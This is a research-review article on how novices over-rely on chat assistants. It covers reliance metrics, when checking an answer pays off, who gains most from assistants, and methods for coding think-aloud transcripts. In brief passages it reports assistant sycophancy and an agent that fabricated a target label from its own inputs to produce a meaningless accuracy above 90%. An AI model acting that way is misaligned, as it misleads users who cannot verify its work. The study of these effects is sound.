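# Over-reliance on chat assistants: how much novices gain on complex tasks

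## What over-reliance means and how help can look larger than it is

A chat assistant is a large language model that people use through conversation, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Many people now use one for tasks they have no training in, like fixing code, following a laboratory protocol or deciding whether a symptom needs a doctor. Over-reliance means acting on the assistant's output when that output is wrong or does not help. The risk is greatest on tasks where people cannot check the answer themselves, which are often the tasks where they most need help.

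A beginner in machine learning might paste a program that poorly predicts who earns a high income into a chat assistant and ask what is wrong. The assistant replies with a clear explanation and a new version that runs without errors. One score has gone up a little and another has gone down. The beginner doesn't know which score matters or what a good score would be on this data, and so can't tell whether the new version is better. In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gave eight students a repair task of this kind, with GPT-4o mini as the assistant.

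### Reliance and its four outcomes

A novice is someone with little knowledge or practice in the task at hand, even if they are skilled at other things, such as a surgeon writing their first computer program. A complex task has several steps that affect one another and no simple test that immediately shows when a step is wrong.

Reliance means acting on the assistant's output. Unlike trust, it is visible to an observer. Lee and See write in *Trust in automation* (2004) that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". The two often occur together, but an operator may trust a machine and have no time to switch it on, or a novice may doubt an answer and use it anyway because they have no other. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

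An assistant's suggestion is either right or wrong, and the user either follows or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. Suppose an assistant makes 20 suggestions, 14 right and 6 wrong, and a user follows 13 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones.

| | User follows | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion is right | Appropriate reliance on the assistant: 13 | Under-reliance: 1 |
| Suggestion is wrong | Over-reliance: 5 | Appropriate reliance on oneself: 1 |

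The over-reliance rate is 5/6, or 83%, because the user could over-rely only on the six wrong suggestions. The under-reliance rate is 1/14, or 7%. The user decided correctly 13 + 1 = 14 times out of 20. Someone who followed all 20 suggestions without reading them would also have scored 14.

A second user rejects all six wrong suggestions but also rejects six of the right ones. This user scores 8 + 6 = 14 too, but needs the opposite advice from the first user, because their over-reliance rate is zero and their under-reliance rate is 43%.

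Counting how often people follow the assistant does not solve the problem either. The first user followed 18 of 20 suggestions, and anyone who does that can score from 12 to 16, depending on which two they reject. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example. If an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. Yet researchers still report total accuracy most often. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance in some form. Of these, 16 reported accuracy, 13 an over-reliance rate and only 8 an under-reliance rate.

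Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish following the AI too often or too seldom from following it on the wrong occasions. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from their own. To apply this to the 20 suggestions, assume that the user had a different idea each time, that one of the two was always right, and that an ideal judge could tell which. The ideal judge follows 14 suggestions and scores 20. Always following the assistant, the better of the two sources, scores 14, so good judgement could add six points.

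The first user gains none of the six. An ideal judge who had to follow 18 suggestions would score 16, so four of the missing points come from following too often and two from doubting the wrong suggestions. The second user followed only eight, and an ideal judge limited to eight would also score 14, so all six missing points come from following too seldom. Guo and colleagues argue that the remedies differ too. In their view, telling people how accurate the AI is may correct a general misjudgement of its quality, while people who fail to weigh the particular case may need better incentives or a clearer display.

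A better total score can hide over-reliance, as an experiment from before chat assistants shows. In *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka had 80 undergraduates monitor a simulated flight with 100 events that called for a response. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it. But on six events the aid stayed silent, and the students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, against 0.18 for the others. On six more, the aid recommended the wrong action, contradicting gauges that the students knew to be accurate, and they followed it 3.92 times out of six. Excessive faith in the aid does not explain this well, because the students underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that its directives were right about 82% of the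 time, when the true figure was 94%.

### What counts as a mistake

Some researchers count over-reliance more strictly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues in which over-reliance occurs only when a person first gives the right answer alone, then sees wrong advice and switches to it. If the person was already wrong and the advice was wrong too, the scheme records nothing, since nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or agreed with it. This is cleaner and suits experiments in which people answer every question before they see the advice, but it works less well for novices. The beginner with the faulty program had no first answer to abandon, so the scheme would leave out much of what happened.

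The choice of denominator also matters. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering quiz questions with AI help, found that the AI misled teams on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started with the right answer, while teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help. The 1.7% is far below the 83% in the worked example, but the 83% is a share of wrong suggestions. The 1.7% is a share of all the occasions when teams began with the right answer, so it will stay low if the AI seldom suggests a different one. Still, the quiz result shows that people can err more by ignoring an AI than by following it.

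A deeper objection is that following a wrong answer is not always poor judgement. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, uses Fok and Weld's distinction between judging a decision by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should go with the AI, even though it will occasionally be wrong. The same reasoning applies to the 20 suggestions. A novice who would get six right alone, and cannot tell the good suggestions from the bad, does best by following all of them. The outcome count records six cases of over-reliance, even though the novice has gained eight correct decisions.

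I think both ways of counting are needed.

 The outcome count shows where errors got through, and the strategy count shows whether the person could reasonably have done better.

### Person alone, person with assistant, assistant alone

A study can measure a person working alone, a person working with the assistant, and the assistant given the whole task directly. Comparing people who have the assistant with similar people who do not gives the uplift, which shows whether access helps. Comparing people who have the assistant with the assistant alone shows whether they add to its work or lose some of it. Comparing the assistant alone with people alone shows which is stronger to begin with, and so how much the assistant could help. In the worked example, the novice scores 6 alone and 14 with the assistant, an uplift of 8. The assistant alone also scores 14, so the novice has added nothing to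 its work.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. People with AI did better than people alone by g = 0.53, where g is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person with AI scores higher than about 70% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). The same team's earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found the same pattern with mostly older, non-generative systems.

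The positive result rests on far more evidence than the negative one. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average predicts little about any particular task. Some tasks can't be tested with the assistant alone because they require physical work, such as handling a pipette. But when a study could have tested the assistant alone and did not, a large uplift doesn't show whether users got most of the help the assistant could give or only a small part of it.

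### How help can look larger than it is

People can easily mistake speed for finished work. An assistant can speed up the steps of a task whether or not they are the right steps, a pattern known as accelerated implementation. Someone who completes four of five steps, when others complete two, has made real progress but still has no result. Average times can also mislead when they cover only the people who finished. *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that in an experiment by Peng and colleagues, people who completed the task took an average of 71 minutes with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and 161 minutes without it. That is a saving of 55.8%, but it doesn't show how many people finished.

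The gain in speed can be real. *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025) compared times on a task that every participant completed, so dropouts could not distort the average. The students took about 14 minutes with Copilot and 21 without. A field study of developers, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), measured completion separately and found that it depended on how they used Copilot. Those who used only its chat completed more tasks than those who worked without Copilot. Those who used only its in-code suggestions did not, although both groups reported a lighter workload.

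The benefit people feel can also differ from the benefit a study measures. Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) had 24 people write Python programs with an early version of Copilot and with ordinary code completion. Copilot did not clearly improve either completion time or success rate. Yet 19 of the 24 preferred it, and *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023) reports that they named time saved as one of its benefits. Copilot often gave them a useful starting point and spared them a search online, which people may reasonably value, but their preference is not evidence that they finished sooner. The felt benefit can also be smaller than the measured one. Skitka's students scored higher with the aid but found the work no easier.

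Good work done with an assistant is weak evidence of what the user can do without it. A beginner may hand in a working program and be unable to repair the next one alone. Only a later test without the assistant can show whether they can, and the pooled estimates of Vaccaro and colleagues do not establish any effect on learning or on how well people keep their skills. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgement in a particular case, from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting the system replace one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. For example, a person who follows only correct advice never over-relies but may still learn nothing. How much this matters depends on the work. For someone who will always have the assistant, performance with it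 may be the right measure, provided they can still notice when it fails.

### From autopilots to coding assistants

In 1997, well before chat assistants, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". Lee and See give examples of both. After the automated navigation on the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, on the other hand, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Later experiments, which multiplied around 2020, typically gave people a single recommendation from an AI and recorded whether they took it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chat is harder to divide into single recommendations that a user either accepts or rejects. A reply can be partly right, a user can take only part of it, and an early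 suggestion can shape everything the user asks afterwards.

Coding assistants brought the problem into open-ended work. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers use Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's Codex models, and found two ways of working. In "acceleration mode", programmers already knew what to do next and used Copilot to get there faster. In "exploration mode", they were unsure how to proceed and used it to find a starting point or compare options. In one scenario the researchers built from their observations, a newcomer to a plotting library asks Copilot for a histogram. Several of the suggestions look alike, which makes her confident in them, and she copies part of one, runs it and inspects the chart. If the chart is wrong, it may well look wrong to her, whereas the beginner with the income program has only a few scores and doesn't know what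 they should be.

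## Why novices find plausible answers hard to judge

The beginner with the income program could have tried to find out what the scores should be, but that would have taken time and might still not have exposed the fault. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often over-rely on AI because they weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, mostly without being aware of it, and accept the answer when a check does not seem worth it.

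### When checking pays

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this choice in words, but a simple formula shows more clearly how novices and experts differ. Let p be the chance, in the user's eyes, that an answer is right, and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. Let c be the cost of checking, in the same units as L, and d the chance that a check exposes an error if there is one. Someone who accepts the answer unchecked expects to lose (1 − p)L. A check prevents a share d of that loss, so it pays when

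d(1 − p)L > c.

In a made-up example, an expert and a novice read the same answer. Both think it is 80% likely to be right, and both would lose 100 if they acted on it and it was wrong.

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking (c) | 5 | 15 |
| Chance that a check exposes an error (d) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Expected loss that a check prevents | 18 | 6 |
| Expected total cost with a check | 7 | 29 |
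| Expected total cost without a check | 20 | 20 |

Both choose sensibly when the expert checks the answer and the novice accepts it. But the novice still has an expected loss of 20, and checking more carefully would barely reduce it. Even if checking took no effort, the novice would miss 70% of the errors and have an expected loss of 14.

By the same formula, each of them should stop checking once their confidence in an answer reaches 1 − c/(dL). The expert should check any answer that seems less than 94% likely to be right, and the novice only those that seem less than 50% likely. If a wrong answer led to a loss of more than 250, checking would be worthwhile for the novice too, though at that point it may be more efficient to ask someone who knows.

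The formula overstates the benefit of checking because it assumes that users who find an error have a better answer, and that they never reject a right one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had people without specialist knowledge answer multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

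Experts also reject right answers. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos, and experts then reviewed it. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs. At those rates, a check in the example above would prevent a loss of 8.8. If rejecting a right answer cost as much as accepting a wrong one, false alarms would add a loss of 8, leaving a net benefit of only 0.8 before counting the effort of checking. The experts also did not always act when they noticed a problem. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

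Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 731 online workers which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. People who saw only the suggestion over-relied more on medium mazes than on easy ones. Drawing the AI's path on the maze, so that people could trace it, reduced over-reliance on the hardest mazes but made no clear difference on the others. Listing the path as written directions was no better than giving no explanation. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. In an exploratory condition with 15 people, the path changed colour where it broke through a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit.

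These results are good evidence that people respond to the cost and benefit of checking. But checking a maze takes no special knowledge, and anyone who traces the path carefully will find the broken wall. The experiments therefore varied c and L while d stayed high for anyone willing to make the effort. On a complex task, a novice may see the error and not recognise it.

### What makes a wrong answer look right

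Readers often have little to go on except how an answer is written. Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate, from a model's explanation alone, the chance that its answer was right. When comparing a right answer with a wrong one, people gave the right one a higher estimate about 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75 to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all since replaced, and the researchers had chosen questions that the models answered correctly only 50 to 63% of the time. Newer assistants make fewer mistakes on such questions, but the length of an answer is still a poor sign of its accuracy.

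An answer can seem more reliable because it arrives quickly or reads easily. Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, cite experiments in which people judged an answer more likely to be correct because it appeared sooner after the question. They suggest that quick, fluent output may also make users more confident in their own ability to evaluate it. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, also gives users a poor reason to be confident.

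Wording can also hide errors without making the answer more convincing. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about a moral scenario, with the reasoning behind it. A confident tone cut the odds that a reader reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but did not clearly change how much readers agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. In the formula, tone lowered d but did not clearly change p. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, however, "I am sure" and "I am not sure" strongly changed how likely people thought the answer was to be right, perhaps because those phrases refer directly to the answer.

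Park and colleagues also found that some errors are much harder to notice than others. Readers reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those that left out a necessary step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Omissions are especially hard for novices to notice, because a reader has to know what belongs in an answer to see that it is missing.

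### When there is no ready test

Subject knowledge makes answers easier to check and the checks more reliable. An expert knows which line of a program to look at, while a novice may have to read all of it and look up many of the terms. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise and effort a learner needs to sort usable AI output from unusable output. They argue that this burden falls most heavily on weaker students, who have the least subject knowledge to check with.

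How easily novices can judge an answer also depends on the task. If a program crashes, even a beginner can tell that something is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation helps only if it lets people verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

On some tasks, a wrong answer can pass the check a novice would use. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, asked 20 professionals to predict which employees would leave a company, using an AI agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The data did not record who had left, as stated in the instructions. When the researchers gave the agent the whole task at once, it used some of the columns to make up a label for who had left, then predicted that label from the same columns. The resulting model's accuracy was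 above 90%, but this was meaningless because the label came from the model's own inputs. Eleven of the 20 notebooks that participants submitted had this flaw. A novice who checks the accuracy score will become more confident in a worthless result.

People's reports of their habits fit the cost-benefit account. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a model's output, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. The stakes and their knowledge of the subject influenced whether they checked.

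Deciding when to check an answer is hard because the user has to decide before knowing whether it is wrong. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw no sign of the model's uncertainty checked wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones, using the internet on 57% of the questions the model got wrong and 48% of those it got right. Doubt isn't always enough to protect users either. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed that some users hesitated over false information and then accepted it.

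### Judging one's own judgement

Users have to estimate p, c and d, which the formula treats as known. Tankelevitch and colleagues trace many difficulties of working with generative AI to metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. They compare the user to a manager who hands work to a team.

To write a good prompt, users must know what they want and be able to divide it into parts. If the reply is poor, they must work out whether the prompt was vague, the task is beyond the assistant, or this attempt came out badly. When they judge the output, they need an accurate sense of how reliable their judgment is. To decide whether to delegate at all, they must estimate whether they are more likely to succeed alone or with the assistant.

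Novices who overestimate their ability to spot errors can become too confident in an answer after checking it. Suppose the novice in the table believes that a check would expose 90% of errors, when it would expose only 30%. Checking seems worth the cost of 15, so the novice checks and finds nothing wrong. The novice now thinks the answer is about 98% likely to be right, but the actual probability is 85%, only slightly higher than the 80% before the check.

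The evidence for the metacognitive account is less direct than the evidence from the maze experiments. Much of it comes from research on memory and decision-making, and from short studies of programmers. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a chess study in which players' confidence in themselves, but not their confidence in the AI, predicted how much they relied on it. They also cite students who kept editing Copilot's suggestions and then abandoned them, a pattern seldom seen among experienced developers. However, they also mention a study of beginners learning to program with AI that found no over-reliance.

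The two accounts are compatible, but they call for different remedies. If effort is the obstacle, higher stakes or easier checks should reduce over-reliance, as they did in the mazes. If people don't know what to look for, a bonus will mostly make them spend longer checking and still miss the error.

### Who should gain most

On one view, chat assistants give expert knowledge to people who lack it, so novices should gain most and the gap between novices and experts should narrow. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models this view formally. A worker with knowledge x, on a scale from 0 to 1, can solve problems up to difficulty x alone and up to x + r(1 − x) with AI, where r measures how much the AI can add. If r is 0.5, a novice at 0.2 rises to 0.6 and an expert at 0.8 rises to 0.9. The novice gains four times as much as the expert, and the gap between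 them halves from 0.6 to 0.3.

The opposing view is that using advice well takes judgement, so skilled people should gain most and the gap between them and novices should widen. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) proposes, as a compromise, that AI narrows the gap on simple tasks and widens it on complex ones. But complexity may be the wrong dividing line. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of working-age people in the UK in which AI helped most on a task that was complex but unambiguous.

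Both mechanisms can operate at once. In this invented example, users accept the assistant's answer unless they spot an error. Experts spot and fix 90% of errors. Novices spot 30% and can fix half of those, which is 15% of all errors. The figures below are percentages of tasks done correctly.

| Assistant alone | Novice alone | Novice with assistant | Expert alone | Expert with assistant | Gap without and with assistant |
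|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 83 | 90 | 98 | 70, then 15 |
| 40 | 50 | 49 | 70 | 94 | 20, then 45 |

The experts have better judgement in both rows. In one, the assistant is much better than the novice and the expert has little room to improve, so the gap between them narrows. In the other, the assistant is worse than the novice, and the gap widens because the novice loses slightly by using it, while the expert keeps the good answers and repairs most of the bad ones.

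Experiments differ on who gains from AI. In a randomized experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that AI helped everyone, but helped less-educated participants more. More-educated participants used it somewhat more effectively, such as by writing more detailed prompts, but not by enough to reverse the result. Dang and Nguyen cite an experiment by Otis and colleagues that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. Strong performers did better with it and weak performers did worse. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on.

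Dang and Nguyen argue that the outcome depends on who does the checking. In their study, a tutor checked AI-generated podcasts and study guides before first-year economics students saw them. The average gain was 2.34 marks out of 50, and about three quarters of it came from the lowest-scoring fifth. Their account would have been weakened if the gains had gone to middling or strong students instead. But weaker students might have benefited from any extra material, checked or not, and the researchers did not assign students at random. A better test would be to give some students checked material and others the same material unchecked.

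To support the levelling view, a trial should show that novices gain more than experts in correct, finished results, on a task where experts also have room to improve. A narrower gap in steps completed or in polish would not be enough. A trial supports the widening view if experts pull further ahead, and most clearly if both groups receive the same advice and novices accept more of its errors. Tasks that novices cannot do at all alone are a poor test because novices start with no correct work, so any correct result counts as a gain even if most of what they produce is wrong.

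### What better models change

A more accurate assistant gives users good reason to set p higher, which makes checking less worthwhile for everyone. If p rises to 0.98 in the original example, the expert's check would prevent a loss of only 1.8 at a cost of 5, so the expert should stop checking too. The expected loss from accepting falls from 20 to 2 for both the novice and the expert.

A novice's check can do harm when only 2% of the assistant's answers are wrong. Suppose the novice still spots 30% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of right answers, the false-alarm rate of the experts in *EduPanel*. Out of 1,000 answers, the novice would reject 6 of the 20 wrong ones and 98 of the 980 right ones. Human checking then adds most where the person knows something the assistant does not, such as what the results are for.

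Greater accuracy does not make a model's remaining errors easier to find. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model's explanation helps a reader judge its answer. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to score among the lowest, mainly because their explanations did less to expose wrong answers. The researchers also examined one small model's wrong answers to arithmetic problems, looking at those that raters had accepted when they saw no explanation. Seeing the explanation led raters to reject 72% of such answers before a round of training on people's preferences between answers, and 60% afterwards.

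The raters in those comparisons were other language models, which the researchers had checked against only 19 students. Accurate models also tend to fail on harder questions, where errors would be hard to spot anyway. Still, the results suggest that d will not automatically rise with p.

People are also tempted to use better assistants for larger tasks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling quickly while slow feedback and scarce expertise keep raising the cost of verifying it, so people will use more unverified work. If a novice trusts a 98% accurate assistant with a job where an error costs 1,000 instead of 100, the expected loss is 20, the same as with an 80% accurate assistant on the smaller job.

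## How think-aloud speech and chat transcripts are turned into a measure

As the example of the 20 suggestions showed, people can reach the same score in very different ways. Someone may repair a program through sound judgement, by luck or by pasting in whatever the assistant wrote, and the score doesn't show which.

Van den Broek (2026) describes a similar pattern in reading in *Using think-aloud methods to investigate inter- and intra-individual differences in reading processes*. In several studies, schoolchildren said what they were thinking as they read a story. The struggling readers either mostly repeated the text or added ideas of their own that were often wrong. The two groups did equally badly on the tests afterwards but benefited from different kinds of teaching.

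To find out how people reached a result, researchers record what they say, type and do on screen, then sort the record into categories they can count.

### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud study, participants voice their thoughts while they work. The theory behind the method comes largely from the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report what they are currently attending to because it is still in short-term memory. If a researcher asks about something participants never attended to, they have to guess.

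Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of speech. At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person only has to say it. At Level 2, the person has to find words for a thought that isn't verbal, such as the shape of a chart. At Level 3, the person does extra thinking to speak, for example by picking out thoughts of a certain kind or giving reasons for them. They expect only Level 3 to change how someone does the task.

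A session usually begins with a warm-up, because people are used to explaining themselves to a listener and need practice at thinking aloud without explaining. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, suggest multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. A participant doing this as intended mutters fragments such as "carry the 2" and "one forty four" rather than explaining how to multiply. The researcher then sets the real task and asks the participant to concentrate on it and say whatever comes to mind.

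When a participant falls silent, the researcher gives a neutral reminder. Van den Broek's team asked "what are you thinking now?" and avoided questions like "can you explain that?", which can steer the answer. Van den Broek also advises researchers to record the session and transcribe it in full before categorising it, in case they later change the categories.

Asking novices to explain their thinking, rather than just voice it, can make a study underestimate over-reliance. A novice who is asked why they believe a wrong answer may, while looking for a reason, notice an error they would have missed alone. Ericsson and Simon report that when people have to explain their thinking, their performance often changes, mostly for the better.

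Some studies mix thinking aloud with explaining. In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students on an introductory course write a program with help from ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. In the warm-up, the students had to voice their thoughts and explain their actions, and some may have kept explaining during the main task.

### Does speaking change the work?

In a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies, Fox, Ericsson and Best examined whether thinking aloud changes performance. According to Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, it found that performance did not change when people only voiced their thoughts, but improved when they had to add something, such as an explanation. Double and Birney also describe an exception. On a test of abstract reasoning, older adults who thought aloud without being asked to explain anything gained the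 equivalent of 11 IQ points on average, while younger adults gained nothing.

A much larger experiment found that people did slightly worse when thinking aloud. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud while trying to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic, and 60 others do the same task without being told to speak. The think-aloud group solved 49% of the problems, against 53% of the same problems for the other group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067). The think-aloud group was also clearly slower, averaging 125 seconds against 118. Both groups found the same problems hard, which suggests that speaking slowed people down without changing how they reasoned.

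The effect of thinking aloud is less clear when a novice debugs a program with a chat assistant. The novice has to read long replies, write prompts and speak, and all three use language. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* lists several ways in which thinking aloud might affect physicians making a diagnosis. Speech could compete with the diagnosis for attention, which in a study of reliance would probably make over-reliance look more common. But it could also make people reflect more, or want to look good to the researcher, which would make over-reliance look rarer. The 94 studies came out long before ChatGPT, so they can't show which effect is stronger. A silent group with the same task and assistant would help, at least for outcomes that researchers can measure without speech.

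Even short, repeated questions about how sure novices are may change how well they do. Double and Birney had older adults rate their confidence while solving reasoning problems. The ratings improved the scores of people who were confident in their reasoning and lowered the scores of those who were not.

### From a record to a label

Researchers code a record by dividing it into units and labeling each unit from a codebook, a list of categories with definitions and examples. Van den Broek recommends basing the categories on a theory chosen in advance, because speech is too varied to sort consistently with categories made up along the way. Researchers often combine the two approaches. Prather and colleagues started with 15 codes, 11 of them from earlier research on how students program, and added three when they saw difficulties that the list did not cover.

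In an invented example, a novice has to repair a program that predicts which gym members will cancel. Only one member in ten cancels, and the program hardly ever predicts a cancellation. The researchers have planted one fault by leaving out any correction for how rare cancellations are.

The novice says, "Age and fees are on such different scales, that must be it," and asks the assistant for code to put all the columns on one scale. The assistant calls this a good idea and supplies the code. The novice pastes it in and runs the program, but the scores stay the same because it uses decision trees, which work equally well on any scale. The novice then asks what else could be wrong, and the assistant suggests giving cancellations more weight or using more trees. The novice says, "No idea what weight means," then adds more trees and moves on.

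A coder first has to choose the unit to label. In the debugging study with eight students, Bo and colleagues labelled each turn of the conversation. For a later experiment, *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) divided the work into chunks, each a series of questions, replies and code changes with a single goal. The gym example has two chunks, one about scale and one about finding another cause. It also contains three suggestions, which a coder could label separately.

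The next label records whether the user or the assistant led. In the scheme from the eight-student study, users lead when they ask specific, planned questions, and the assistant leads when users ask open questions and follow its suggestions. The novice led on the question of scale, and the assistant led after that. A user who leads can still be wrong, as one of those eight students also found after asking for code to standardise the data.

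Coders need an answer key to label the advice as right or wrong, which is why researchers plant the faults themselves. The key has to allow for different solutions, since the novice could also deal with rare cancellations by changing the mix of examples the program learns from. It also has to define "right". Bo and colleagues counted any sound method aimed at a real fault as right, but found that a student could make such a repair and still get a lower score.

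Finally, the coder notes what the user did with the advice, and the outcome follows from the last two labels.

| Suggestion | Who led | Does it help? | What the user did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the columns on one scale | User | No | Used it | Over-reliance |
| Give cancellations more weight | Assistant | Yes | Skipped it | Under-reliance |
| Use more trees | Assistant | No | Used it | Over-reliance |

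The choice of unit affects the result. If each suggestion is a unit, the novice over-relied twice and under-relied once. If each chunk gets one label based on what the user did to the program, both chunks count as over-reliance and the missed good advice isn't counted.

The measure depends just as much on definitions. *Invisible Saboteurs* defines over-reliance as beginning with a mistaken question from the user, which the chatbot then confirms. That definition fits the request about scale, but not the extra trees, which were the assistant's idea. The codebook also has a fifth outcome, "conceptual", for questions asked only to understand something. If the novice had asked what weight means and changed nothing in the program, the coder would have used that label.

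Messages that mean little by themselves can be important for measuring reliance. In *Decoding Instructional Dialogue*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025) studied how teachers use an AI platform. To build their codebook, they read each request together with the reply and the teacher's next message, which often showed what the teacher thought of the reply. They then coded 104,266 messages one at a time and left vague ones such as "continue" and "yes" out of the totals. Excluding these messages makes sense for counting what teachers ask for, but in a study of reliance, a "yes" may be someone accepting a wrong answer.

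### Whether two coders agree

Since these labels involve judgement, two people usually code part of the record separately and compare results. The plain percentage of agreement can flatter them, because two coders who both say "no" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of units on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each used the labels as often as they actually did but assigned them at random. Suppose two coders both judge the same 100 turns, deciding for each whether the user over-relied on the assistant.

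| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Coder A: no | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 14 + 74 = 88 turns, so pₒ is 0.88. Each says "yes" 20% of the time, so by chance both would say "yes" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the turns and "no" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. That makes pₑ = 0.68 and

κ = (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.20 / 0.32 = 0.625.

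*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) uses the common Landis and Koch thresholds, which count a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 as "substantial" agreement. Yet the two coders agreed on only 14 of the 26 turns that at least one of them marked as over-reliance. Each would still report an over-reliance rate of 20%. Readers can trust that rate more than any claim about which turns or users went wrong.

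Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If the 88 agreements were 44 "yes" and 44 "no", kappa would be 0.76. If they were 2 "yes" and 86 "no", it would be 0.18. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends reading kappa together with the plain percentage and other measures. This will matter more as assistants improve, because wrong advice will become rarer, so kappa for over-reliance may fall even if the coders are just as careful.

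Published agreement scores often come from the round of coding in which the coders finally agreed. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, two coders labelled the work of three participants and revised the definitions until kappa reached at least 0.60. Prather and colleagues discussed their disagreements after each participant, reached 0.74 on the fourth, and then divided up the rest. Discussing disagreements is a good way to improve a codebook, but coding a new sample would test it more fairly.

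Two coders can also agree because they share an expectation. One of the coders for *Invisible Saboteurs* had designed the experiment, run the sessions and already formed a view of how the two chatbots affected people. The team considered this knowledge essential for interpreting long, complicated sessions. They paired that person with a coder who had observed only two sessions. A coder who did not know which chatbot each participant had used would have been a stronger safeguard.

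### What each record misses

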